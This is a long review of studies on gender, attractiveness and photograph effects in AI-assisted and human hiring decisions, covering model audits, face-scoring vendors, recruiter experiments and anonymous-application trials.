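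Whether the model sees a résumé explains another large part of the disagreement. Most recent models lean towards the woman when they compare two detailed and equally good applications. When a model sees only a job advertisement, it has only its associations between jobs and genders to go on, so its choice follows them more closely. Small changes to the prompt can then have very large effects, as reversing the order did for Ministral.

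Men's higher salary estimates don't necessarily conflict with women's higher interview rates. GPT-4o-mini invited women more often in one audit and estimated higher salaries for the men's versions in another. The crossed test traced the salary gap to the descriptions, whereas DeepSeek's estimates did respond to the name and pronouns. This may be because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and women are often paid less. An interview decision is a judgment about what an employer should do, which is closer to what developers train models to treat fairly. Keita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

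The type of model also matters. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes a 2024 test of three embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. Keita and colleagues report that these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Embedding models don't write answers, so findings about chat models may not apply to them. An employer could easily use both in one product, with an embedding model finding candidates and a chat model scoring them.

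Differences in study design haven't explained all the conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men, while Wang and colleagues found that it favoured women, though both used paired résumés. The two teams used different scales, jobs and gender signals, and nobody has changed these one at a time to find which reverses the result. It is also unclear why some models of similar size and age, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, chose opposite genders for the same advertisements.

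There is little evidence about the newest models. *Minimal But Conditional* found very small gender gaps in three models that were current in July 2026, even when the prompt mentioned "culture fit". The newest model audited in the table is GLM-5.1, from April 2026. The newest models in these audits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are mostly small or inexpensive versions, and Gao and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. These audits don't include the flagship models that the three companies have released since GPT-5, whose gaps could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

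Even less is known about whether recent models still favour the gender that fits the job when they screen complete résumés. The best evidence of that pattern comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Gao and colleagues could extend it by breaking down their existing results by job title, which might also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini gave mixed answers that averaged out to nearly zero.

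## What changes when the system sees a face?

When a vision-language model has little information besides a face, gender and looks change most of its answers. When it also has a full résumé, the gap between women and men is usually about a point or less out of 100, even with a photograph. One model, however, gave men a seven-point advantage for construction work once it had their photographs.

### Attractiveness and the choice of a job

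The attractiveness halo effect is the tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues, such as competence. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, tested whether vision-language models show it too. They ran photographs of 462 people, all in identical clothes against plain backgrounds, through the beauty filter of a popular selfie app, which gave them 924 images including the originals. Human raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive after the filter and none less attractive.

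Seven open models from 2023 to 2025 then answered 91 either-or questions about each image, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, or a doctor or a nurse. The models were given no résumé and no "can't tell" option. The researchers asked every question in four different orders to cancel out any preference for the first option.

On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers in 86.2% of the scenarios. The preprint gives a slightly lower overall average, 83.8%, and separate figures for the job questions.

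| Type of question | Example | Number of scenarios | Scenarios in which the filter changed the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs stereotyped by gender | Doctor or nurse | 19 | 73.7% |
| Jobs stereotyped by race | Cleaner or security guard | 12 | 79.8% |
| Jobs stereotyped by looks | Model or makeup artist | 8 | 91.1% |
| Good trait or bad trait | Confident or insecure | 33 | 92.6% |

The filter mattered least for gender-stereotyped jobs, probably because the models were already using gender to answer. They gave significantly different answers for men's and women's faces in 93.2% of those scenarios, and all of these differences matched the stereotype.

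The filter also changed answers about women more than answers about men in all seven models. In five, gender differences across all the scenarios were larger for the filtered faces. If Joanna Pryce retouched her résumé photograph, most of these models would probably rate her as more confident, but some might also be less likely to identify her as an engineer.

These percentages count the scenarios with a detectable difference and don't measure its size. With 924 images, a small shift is enough to be statistically significant. The filter also makes people look younger, so age may explain part of the effect. Guessing someone's job from a face is a very different task from deciding whether to interview them. The models were fairly small, partly because the licences forbid sending the photographs to commercial services such as GPT-4.

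### The setting of the photograph

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, studied a task closer to a hiring decision. They gave models a job description and a nameless résumé of low or medium quality, and asked ten questions about the candidate's competence, each answered on a rating scale. The jobs were user interface designer, backend developer and regulatory affairs specialist. The researchers then added something irrelevant, either a paragraph about a hobby such as cycling or baking, or a picture of the kind people post on social media. They generated 3,000 such pictures, spread evenly over 25 settings and six combinations of race and gender.

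The pictures generally shifted the ratings more than the paragraphs did. The fairest comparison is within GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (both 2024), the only models tested with both. No hobby paragraph changed GPT-4o's total over the ten questions by as much as one point. A picture in an office raised it by 1.9 points and a studio portrait by 1.7, while a music-related picture made no difference. GPT-4o-mini's total changed by less than 0.3 points with any paragraph and rose by up to 2.6 with a picture.

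The largest LLaVA-OneVision model (2024), by contrast, added between 3.5 and 5.7 points whatever the picture showed, and the larger InternVL2.5 (2024) subtracted between 0.6 and 0.8. Words generally mattered less than pictures, but the smallest Llama 3.1, a text model, lowered its total for every hobby, by 4.7 points for baking.

Kim and colleagues made every face "good-looking", so their test measures the effect of the setting and can't show a preference for attractive people. They also compared candidates with a picture to candidates without one, so LLaVA-OneVision's increase may be a reaction to having any picture at all. The differences between settings are better evidence, and several models favoured professional-looking places. An applicant with the money for a studio portrait would gain from that, whatever their gender.

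The researchers compared groups in three small models and found no consistent effect of gender. LLaVA-OneVision scored men higher than women, by about 0.13 points among Asian candidates and 0.8 among white ones. InternVL2.5 also scored men higher among Asian and white candidates, but it scored women slightly higher among Black candidates.

### What a photograph adds to a full résumé

In these tests, the candidates differed only in what the researchers added. Real women and men in the same occupation differ on average in education and experience, and a model may respond to those differences as well as to gender. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) set out to measure the two effects separately in *PopResume*.

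The researchers drew 60,884 workers aged 18 to 44 in five occupations from a US census survey, keeping each person's gender, race, age, state and education. They estimated years of experience from another national survey. They took first names from birth records matching each person's gender and age, and surnames from census data by race. They used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, so the women and men in the collection differ roughly as they do in the real workforce. They produced each résumé as plain text, as a page image, and as a page image with a computer-generated portrait. Models scored the candidates from 0 to 100 for suitability.

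The next step was to split the gap in scores into three parts. Let S(g, q, p) be the average score of candidates of gender g who have the qualifications typical of gender q and the proxies typical of gender p. Qualifications here are education and years of experience, and proxies are the name and the state. With M for men and W for women:

total effect = S(M, M, M) − S(W, W, W)

direct effect = S(M, W, W) − S(W, W, W)

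path through qualifications = ½ × [S(M, M, W) − S(M, W, W) + S(M, M, M) − S(M, W, M)]

path through proxies = ½ × [S(M, W, M) − S(M, W, W) + S(M, M, M) − S(M, M, W)]

The direct effect is what a woman would gain from being a man while keeping a woman's typical name, state, education and experience. The other two formulas change one group of details at a time and average the two possible orders, because the answer can depend on which group changes first. The three parts add up to the total.

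When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, it favoured women by 0.88 points directly and by 0.78 through proxies, but favoured men by 1.63 through qualifications. The total was 0.03 points in favour of women. An auditor who compared only average scores would have found almost no gap, although the model was responding to gender in three ways. US law treats a gap that comes from relevant experience more leniently than one that comes from a name.

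The direct effect is less reliable than the total effect when a résumé has no photograph. It differed from zero in 49 of 80 such cases across the gender and race tests, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred these traits from the text. But gender could reach the text only through the name, state, education and experience, which already belong to the other two paths. To keep the calculation stable, the researchers grouped first names as male, female or neutral, states into four regions and education into three levels. Any reaction to a finer difference, such as between a master's degree and a doctorate, may therefore be wrongly counted as part of the direct effect.

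With a portrait, gender can affect the score directly, because the researchers generated the portrait from the candidate's gender, race and age. They compared résumés with and without portraits for four vision-language models and five occupations. The direct effect of gender was noticeably larger with a portrait in 8 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows GPT-4o's results in points out of 100, with the signs reversed so that positive numbers favour women.

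| Occupation | Total effect, no photograph | Total effect, photograph | Direct effect, no photograph | Direct effect, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteachers | +0.73 | +1.16 | +0.36 | +0.91 |
| Registered nurses | +0.21 | +0.31 | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.58 |
| Software developers | +0.36 | +0.19 | +0.63 | +0.53 |
| Accountants | −0.29 | −0.39 | +1.15 | −0.39 |
| Construction labourers | +0.48 | −0.60 | −0.02 (not significant) | −1.16 |

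GPT-4o slightly favoured women for construction work without photographs, but favoured men when photographs were added. The photographs also widened the gap between its preference for women as teachers and as construction labourers from about 0.25 points to about 1.75, in line with the stereotype. Software development was an exception, as GPT-4o still favoured women for that job.

Only InternVL2 (2024) produced a large effect with photographs. Its total gap for construction labourers grew from 0.07 points in favour of men without photographs to 7.16 with them. Every other direct effect with a photograph was below two points. Photographs sometimes reduced the direct effect. For construction labourers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's (2025) direct effect in favour of men fell from 2.96 points without photographs to 0.44 with them.

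The portraits could also introduce error. If the image generator gave glasses or a certain haircut to men more often than to women, a model's reaction to those features would count as a reaction to gender.

### How often models decline to judge a face

A face doesn't show whether a hospital worker is a nurse or a doctor, so a careful model would decline to choose. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) measured how often eight models declined, using 1,505 real photographs of adults and multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare.

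Of the 21 hiring questions, 15 contained the evidence needed for an answer. In one, the candidate had met every criterion in the interview, and the model had to say whether to shortlist them. For the other six, such as whether a person in aviation was more likely to be a pilot or a flight attendant, the right answer was "Cannot tell". The first column below shows how often each model picked a role or status that a face can't reveal, averaged over the three fields. The second shows the share of all the hiring questions that it answered correctly.

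| Model | Release year | Chose a role or status instead of declining | Right answers on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 2025 | 5.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 2025 | 6.9% | 67.4% |
| InternVL3 | 2025 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | 13.1% | 97.0% |
| CogVLM | 2023 | 30.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | 31.9% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2024 | 82.2% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2024 | 99.0% | 54.2% |

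Newer models usually declined more often, but Qwen3-VL guessed more than twice as often as its predecessor. GPT-5.2 rarely guessed, so most of its errors on hiring must have come from the 15 questions that described a qualified candidate. It may have refused to recommend anyone based on a photograph, which would have counted as an error because answers outside the listed options were marked wrong.

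How often a model declines to answer is separate from whether it treats groups equally. Llama 3.2 Vision assigned a role to almost every face, at about the same rate for all groups. Qwen3-VL answered most hiring questions correctly, but it gave men an unfavourable answer 1.4% of the time and women 0.3%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 3.5% and 0.8%. Men were more than four times as likely as women to get an unfavourable answer from either Qwen model, though such answers were rare for both genders. Khazaie and colleagues don't report significance tests.

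Models are more willing to compare faces if the prompt encourages it. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) began with 48 real photographs of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used an image editor to change the face in each one to show every combination of five races and two genders, which produced 480 images. The clothes, pose and background stayed the same.

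The models then saw two versions of a photograph and had to say who probably earned more, who was better educated, or whom they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The researchers asked each question twice with the images swapped, and discarded a comparison if the model refused to answer or chose a different version after the swap. They discarded 9.4% of comparisons about education, 13.4% about income and 35.0% about asking for directions. Refusals made up 87.3% of the discarded comparisons, so the models refused in about 17% of all comparisons.

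The models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the people they would rather approach. These answers probably overstate everyday bias, because the prompt told the models they were taking part in a study of stereotypes and asked them to imitate the judgments people might make. This wording probably also reduced refusals.

Gender mattered much less in another task that was closer to recruitment. Each model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary after seeing a face, an occupation and a short biography without a name. GPT-5 (2025) showed no significant difference between women's and men's faces in any of the six occupations. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) showed a significant difference for cooks and lawyers, and Llama 3.2 (2024) only for cooks. As with names, a model seems to rely less on its associations with gender when it has information about the person.

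### Tools that score faces and video

Specialist vendors were scoring faces before general-purpose models could. The best known was HireVue, a US company that runs video interviews for employers. Harwell (2019) reported in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, a Washington Post article, that facial movements could make up 29% of a candidate's score. That year, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission.

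In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis (Knight, 2021, *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants*, Wired). The company said its research had found that candidates' words had become much better predictors and that the visual analysis no longer added much.

This explanation is consistent with the 29% figure, because a component can have a large weight in a score without making the score more accurate. If that happened at HireVue, facial movements could have changed candidates' rankings while giving employers almost no information about them. HireVue did the research itself, and it had commercial reasons to end a practice that attracted bad publicity.

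For *Objective or Biased* (2021), Harlan and Schnuck, journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested similar software from the Munich company Retorio. It used short videos to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). An actress gave the same answer several times, with and without glasses or a headscarf. The journalists also edited video backgrounds, for instance by adding a bookshelf. The personality scores changed in each case. Retorio replied that such details influence human interviewers too.

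The test involved few people, so it can't show how often the tool would have harmed women who wear headscarves. But putting on glasses doesn't change how conscientious someone is, so at least part of the score measured something other than personality. Retorio conceded this in its reply and in effect said that recruiters make the same mistake.

Employers can now do this without a specialist product, because many general-purpose models accept video. Kim and colleagues gave seven of them silent five-second clips of a white man in an artificial interview, set in an office, a café or a house. The clips raised GPT-4o-mini's total rating by 2.0 to 2.5 points and lowered that of an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.3 to 1.0. The room changed GPT-4o-mini's rating by at most half a point, so most of its increase came from having a video at all. An employer who makes videos optional might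 therefore penalise people who don't send one.

It is unclear how many hiring tools sold in 2025 and 2026 still score candidates' faces. The trade survey of AI interviews put tone of voice and body language in one category, and companies that collect facial recognition data may use it only to confirm who is on the call. Since February 2025, the EU has banned using AI to infer emotions at work.

### Can a face predict a career?

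The strongest case for scoring faces comes from economists. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits of 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. The estimates predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay and seniority, their choice of industry and their career advancement.

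The estimates were only modestly correlated with grades and standardised test scores, yet they improved predictions of careers by about as much as those measures did. If this reflects real differences between people, a photograph contains information that an employer wants and can't find on a transcript. Photographs are also easy to collect, and a face is harder to fake than answers to a personality questionnaire, where applicants can guess what an employer would like. An employer who hires thousands of people can profit from a prediction only slightly better than chance. The economists warn that such screening raises concerns about statistical discrimination and personal autonomy.

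Some evidence also suggests that software can estimate personality from a picture. In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) collected 31,367 photographs from 12,447 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. They trained a program on photographs of some volunteers, then compared its estimates for others with their questionnaire scores. The correlation averaged 0.243 and was highest for conscientiousness, at 0.360 for men and 0.335 for women.

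One objection is that the software may be measuring the photograph rather than the face. People choose their own LinkedIn pictures. A conscientious person may be more likely to iron a shirt, find good light and replace an old photograph, and the program could learn from these habits. The link with personality would then be real, but applicants could easily fake it, and it would disappear once they knew about it. Pay could also influence the picture, because people in senior jobs often have access to a company photographer.

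In the test with the beauty filter, general-purpose models usually judged the same person to be more confident after retouching. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) used software to edit pictures repeatedly, changing features such as lighting and background while keeping the subject recognisable. The edits significantly changed which picture vision-language models chose in tasks that included shopping and hiring, and they also influenced 154 human participants. Making the pictures more alike before the choice reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Neither study tested the economists' software, but the results suggest that a face is easier to improve than the economists assume.

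A more serious objection is that the predictions may be circular. Admissions officers, recruiters and managers saw these graduates' faces and decided who would get into a good school, a well-paid job or a senior post. If they favoured people who merely looked conscientious, a program that detected the same look would predict careers accurately even if the look had nothing to do with ability. An employer who used the program would repeat the old preference and could cite its accuracy as a defence. Amazon's abandoned tool ran a similar risk by learning from past applicants. In a field that men have led, the faces that predict seniority may be those that resemble the people in charge.

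The volunteers' questionnaires avoid this problem, since no manager filled them in. They are evidence that photographs contain some information about personality, but not that this information predicts how well someone does a job. To test that, researchers would need a measure of performance from people who had never seen the employee.

Finally, the effects are small for a decision about one person. A correlation of 0.243 means that the program accounts for about 6% of the variation in a trait. Kachur and colleagues write that, given two people at random, the program would correctly pick the one who scored higher on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

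A photograph is an even weaker guide to job performance than to personality. If conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with performance in some job, and a photograph helps to predict performance only by revealing conscientiousness, then even with the program's best result, its estimate would have a correlation of about 0.07 with performance (0.36 × 0.2). That would account for roughly half of one percent of the variation in performance between employees.

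## How do recruiters choose when they are shown gender and photographs?

If a tool gives Joanna Pryce and the otherwise identical John the same score, the recruiter still sees their names and perhaps their photographs. In experiments that imitate this step, people favoured women for a mathematics task and as nannies, and slightly favoured men for moving furniture. They also tended to choose candidates whom the software ranked first or recommended, so a recruiter's review is a weak safeguard against a biased score. Hiding names and photographs has helped women in some trials and hurt them in others.

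### Choosing from photographs

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Race, Gender and Beauty*, paid 206 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to hire workers for a mathematics task. Each participant made 12 hiring decisions from photographs, each among two, four or eight candidates. Participants earned a dollar for every hard question that one of their hires, picked at random, had answered correctly, so they had a reason to choose well. The photographs came from a research database in which raters had already scored the faces for attractiveness.

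The researchers expected participants to prefer men, since people tend to associate mathematics with men. The participants made the same association, by 43% to 17%, yet they hired women 61% more often than men. They hired Asian candidates 23% more often than white candidates and Black candidates 16% less often. Candidates whose attractiveness was one standard deviation higher were about 10% more likely to be hired, and looks helped women and men about equally.

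Leung and colleagues suspect that participants guessed the study was about gender and overcorrected. Expected performance can't explain the preference for women, because participants predicted nearly equal scores for women and men, and they still favored women after the researchers accounted for those predictions. If overcorrection is the reason, a recruiter who doesn't feel observed might choose differently.

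A third of the participants also saw how many easy questions each candidate had answered correctly. Another third saw a chart comparing women's and men's scores as groups, and the rest saw neither. The table converts the study's estimates into changes in the odds of being hired.

| Comparison | No scores shown | Each candidate's own score | Chart of women's and men's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +43% | +95% | +52% |
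| Asian compared with white candidates | +35% | −7% (not significant) | +43% |
| Black compared with white candidates | +2% (not significant) | −16% (not significant) | −32% |
| One more point on the attractiveness scale | +27% | +3% (not significant) | +17% |

Individual scores removed nearly all the advantage of good looks, probably because they gave participants better information, but the preference for women grew. Leung and colleagues conclude that individual scores also erased the racial differences. Their estimates support this for Asian candidates but not for Black candidates, who were at no measurable disadvantage when participants saw no scores.

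The results for the group chart are a reason for designers of recruiting software to be cautious. The chart showed men ahead by a small margin that could easily be chance, and it didn't reduce the preference for women. It contained no information about race, yet Black candidates did worst with the participants who saw it. The researchers suggest that the chart may have prompted participants to think about other groups and stereotypes about them. Only about 70 people saw each version, so this result needs repeating.

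Black candidates also fared worse in longer lists. Their odds of being chosen were 7% lower than white candidates' when participants chose from two people and 25% lower when they chose from eight. Women's advantage over men did not show a similar trend as lists grew longer.

Comparing candidates side by side may change the result. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Van Geen and Bazerman, 2016), as summarised by Leung and colleagues, reports an experiment in which evaluators who saw one candidate at a time favoured women for language tasks and men for mathematics. The bias disappeared when they judged candidates together. Rozado's language models, by contrast, showed a clear preference only when they compared two résumés. An employer therefore can't assume that a format that makes people fairer will also make software fairer.

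### The gender balance of the list

In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how far the gender balance of a candidate list determines who is chosen. More than 4,900 people in the United States each read eight short biographies, without photographs, of candidates for one of 14 occupations and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned names and pronouns at random, so the same surgeon might be Mary Brown for one participant and Robert Brown for another. Women made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of the list.

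If participants had no preference, women would get about half of the recommendations from a balanced list. Allowing for chance, women got about half in ten of the 14 occupations. The table shows two of those ten and the four exceptions, with 100 participants for each occupation.

| Occupation | Women's share of the workforce | Women's share of the four recommendations | Women's share of first choices |
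|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | 46% |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | 47% |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% (significant) | 53% |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% (significant) | 45% |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% (significant) | 59% |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% (significant) | 53% |

Few plumbers are women, but participants recommended women for plumbing jobs as readily as men when the list contained equal numbers of each. A recruiter with no gender preference would reproduce the balance of the software's list. If one in eight candidates listed is a woman, about one in eight of the recruiter's choices will be too, and correcting the recruiter won't change that.

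Neither balancing the list nor changing the proportions of men and women removed the preference for women as nannies and gynaecologists, which came mainly from female participants. Of the 100 people who saw a balanced list of gynaecologists, 16 recommended four women, when only one or two people would do so by chance. Many explained that a friend would prefer a woman doctor. This preference may reflect concern for patients' comfort more than a belief that women are better doctors, though the effect on male candidates is the same.

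Peng and colleagues argue that people rarely show bias in their first choice and become biased further down the ranking, perhaps through fatigue. The evidence for this is thin. Women got 59% of first choices for gynaecologist and 60% of all four recommendations, so the preference was nearly the same. It was not statistically significant among first choices because there were only a quarter as many of them.

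In some occupations, female and male participants had opposite preferences, so the total looked neutral. Those preferences wouldn't cancel out at a company whose recruiters are nearly all of one gender.

### The order of the list

Both position and gender can influence whom recruiters choose from a ranked list. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) took real lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, each with seven men and three women, and replaced the names. They asked 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk to choose four workers in order of preference for each of three jobs. Some saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order, and some an order rebalanced using a method LinkedIn had used, which put the women in places 2, 4 and 6. The researchers told all participants that an algorithm had ranked the workers using more information than the screen showed.

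The table gives women's share of first choices, followed by their share of all four choices.

| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Rebalanced order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% / 23.3% | 22.0% / 27.3% | 27.7% / 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% / 29.9% | 22.3% / 30.5% | 28.7% / 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% / 28.5% | 24.5% / 31.3% | 27.8% / 32.9% |

The order strongly affected who came first but had a much smaller effect on who made the top four. It would therefore matter more to a customer hiring one person to move a sofa than to an employer drawing up a shortlist of four. These effects are probably larger than they would be on a typical list, because the researchers chose lists where most of the women were near the bottom.

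Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders, so the experiment is a paired audit of human choices. With candidates in TaskRabbit's order, the three underrepresented workers got 23.3% of the choices for moving jobs under women's names and 26.2% under men's names. Their share was higher under women's names for event staffing (by 4.5 percentage points) and shopping (by 2.9 points). Participants thus leaned slightly towards men for the job that people associate with men.

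The researchers conclude that rebalancing works less well where employers have a persistent preference, as in moving jobs. Their figures only partly support this. Women still ended up with a smaller share of choices in moving than in the other two jobs, but rebalancing raised their share most in moving.

Candidates' experience also limited the effect of the list's order. On a list where men had completed far more tasks, rebalancing raised women's share of choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. Where nearly everyone was a beginner, their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. On a third list, women had the better records and got over 40% of the choices in any order. People apparently relied on the software's ranking most when the profiles gave them little reason to disagree.

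### Following a biased recommendation

Employers often present human review as the safeguard against biased software. In one survey cited in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 online participants and 16 occupations. The experiment varied only the candidates' race. All of them were men, because the researchers had found larger racial gaps than gender gaps when AI screened résumés.

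Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Participants worked first without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

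Without AI, and with neutral AI recommendations, people chose white and other candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs such as construction manager, when the AI's recommendations were severely biased towards white candidates, most of the three candidates people chose were white 90.4% of the time. When the bias was reversed, this fell to 9.3%. With a moderate bias, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and people did so 75%.

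The 90% figure can mislead, because a participant who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. In terms of selection rates, about 95% of the favoured candidates and 55% of the others got an interview. The impact ratio is 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold. The candidates were also equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. Recruiters might resist more when the software recommends someone visibly weaker, and few of the participants were professional recruiters.

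People who called the recommendations poor were still influenced by them under some conditions. People made about 13% more choices that went against the stereotype when they first took a test of unconscious racial associations, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

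These studies include no comparable result for gender. The closest evidence is the TaskRabbit experiment, in which women lost many first choices when the ranking put them low. A recruiter would probably also follow a tool that marked Joanna down, especially if John's file looked just as good. The preference for women in the photograph experiment could offset this for some jobs, but none of these studies tested the two influences together.

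### Anonymous applications

The largest complication with hiding names and photographs from recruiters is that some employers were reacting to them in the candidate's favour. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a ten-month trial that the French public employment service ran in 2009 and 2010. The service invited firms with more than 50 employees, and 62% agreed to take part. It then randomly assigned their vacancies to receive either ordinary résumés or ones without the name, gender, age, address and marital status.

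Anonymous resumes hurt candidates who were immigrants, children of immigrants or residents of deprived neighbourhoods. *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that the gap in interview rates between these candidates and others grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points. The gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points.

The result was probably due to which firms volunteered. Volunteer firms that kept receiving ordinary résumés were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that had declined to take part. They may also have excused gaps in a minority candidate's work history, which anonymous résumés showed without any context. Anonymity could cause the same problem for Joanna, since a recruiter who sees a woman's name may assume her fourteen-month gap was parental leave, while one who sees "Candidate 17" may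 assume unemployment. The French government abandoned its plan for compulsory anonymity in 2015, although a trial with volunteers couldn't show what would happen at firms that discriminate.

Women did better than minority candidates in the French trial. Anonymity raised their callback rates, at least when they were competing with men.

A German pilot for the federal anti-discrimination authority covered 8,500 anonymous applications to eight employers, including Deutsche Post, L'Oréal and the Family Ministry. The Local's *No-name job letters 'help women and migrants'* (2012) reports that women and foreigners became more likely to get an interview. *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* (Werner, Grundmann and Rockenbach, 2026) surveys earlier research and finds more mixed results. It lists adverse effects of anonymity for women at some German companies, but also cites a Swedish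 study (Åslund and Skans, 2012) in which anonymity reduced discrimination against both women and ethnic minorities.

Krause-Pilatus, Rinne and Zimmermann ran a randomised trial with new PhD economists who applied to a European research institution. With ordinary applications, women were more likely than men to get an interview. With anonymous ones, that advantage disappeared, while the overall chance of an interview stayed about the same. Anonymity removes an employer's reaction to gender, so it can help or hurt women depending on how the employer treated them before.

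Voluntary schemes are hard to interpret because employers who already favour diversity are more likely to join. Helsinki's city government avoided this problem by requiring anonymous recruitment for some job titles and not others. The City of Helsinki's *Diverse forms of hiring* says it removed names, dates of birth, gender and age from applications for 12 job titles. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and colleagues, 2023) found that applicants with foreign names became more likely to be hired, with no effect on wages or how long people stayed in the job. Announcing the scheme attracted more women applicants, but the scheme apparently didn't help women get hired, since Werner and colleagues list Helsinki among the trials with no improvement or an adverse effect for women.

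*Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* (Rinne, 2025) reviewed trials in Europe, Canada and Australia and concluded that anonymity can reduce some barriers but should be used with caution. The evidence fits that conclusion. The case for compulsory anonymity is strongest where an employer's past decisions show a penalty against a group, and weakest where the group already has an advantage.

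### When hiding gender hides useful information

Werner and colleagues found another way anonymity can hurt women, using an online labour market with 4,674 participants in Britain. Candidates had to click on the colour a word was printed in, so the correct answer for the word "red" printed in blue was blue. Women and men were equally good at this. Each candidate set a performance target, and an employer who couldn't see past results hired one of two candidates based on their targets.

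Every employer chose between a woman and a man. The candidates appeared as "Player K" and "Player L" in half of the experiment, and under first names such as Sarah and Thomas in the other half. The researchers paid some employers for each correct answer, while others earned most of their money only if the person they hired met the target.

Women set lower targets than men of equal ability. Employers generally hired the candidate with the higher target, so women lost out when employers saw only the targets. When employers also saw first names, they expected men to fall further short of their targets than women and adjusted for this. Hiding gender made women 8% less likely to be hired and cut their earnings by about 14%. This held under both payment schemes.

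If Joanna describes the same project more modestly than John, a recruiter who sees both names might therefore judge her more accurately. But the researchers deliberately chose a task without a strong gender stereotype. An employer who believes men are better engineers may not discount John's claims, in which case seeing the names wouldn't help Joanna. Asking both candidates for a work sample would avoid the problem, because the employer wouldn't have to guess how much each one exaggerates.

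### Blind auditions

The best-known case for hiding gender comes from American orchestras, many of which began putting a screen between the musicians and the jury in the 1970s and 1980s. Goldin and Rouse (2000) used the orchestras' different adoption dates to estimate how the screens affected women's chances. Auditions were becoming more open in the same period, but juries could still recognise favourites by sight or from their résumés.

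The study of blind orchestra auditions had mixed results, although people often cite it as proof that blind selection helps women. Werner and colleagues cite it both as evidence that screens reduced discrimination against women and as an example of an adverse effect, because women did worse behind a screen in the semifinals. Critics argue that the estimates are too imprecise to support the strong claims people make about them. The orchestras also chose when to adopt screens, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.

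Even a large benefit from blind auditions in orchestras wouldn't carry over directly to anonymous résumés. A jury behind a screen hears the candidate do the job, while a recruiter reads the candidate's own account of past work. That account may still contain proxies for gender, and its tone may depend on how willing the candidate is to boast.

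## Can the ranking itself be corrected?

Developers can narrow the gap between women and men in a ranking, but the methods that have worked best need access to either the model's internals or data on each candidate's gender. The easiest methods, deleting names and telling the model to be fair, solve only part of the problem or none. Because recruiters tend to follow the software's order, an employer can't count on them to correct a biased score.

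### Deleting names, gender fields and photographs

Deleting a gender signal can nearly eliminate that signal's effect on scores. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this on 60 Japanese-format résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and GPT-4o (2024), scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 women's and 12 men's names. The women's versions scored 0.16 points higher on average and were ahead in all four jobs (finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse). When a filter replaced every name with a placeholder, the gap practically disappeared.

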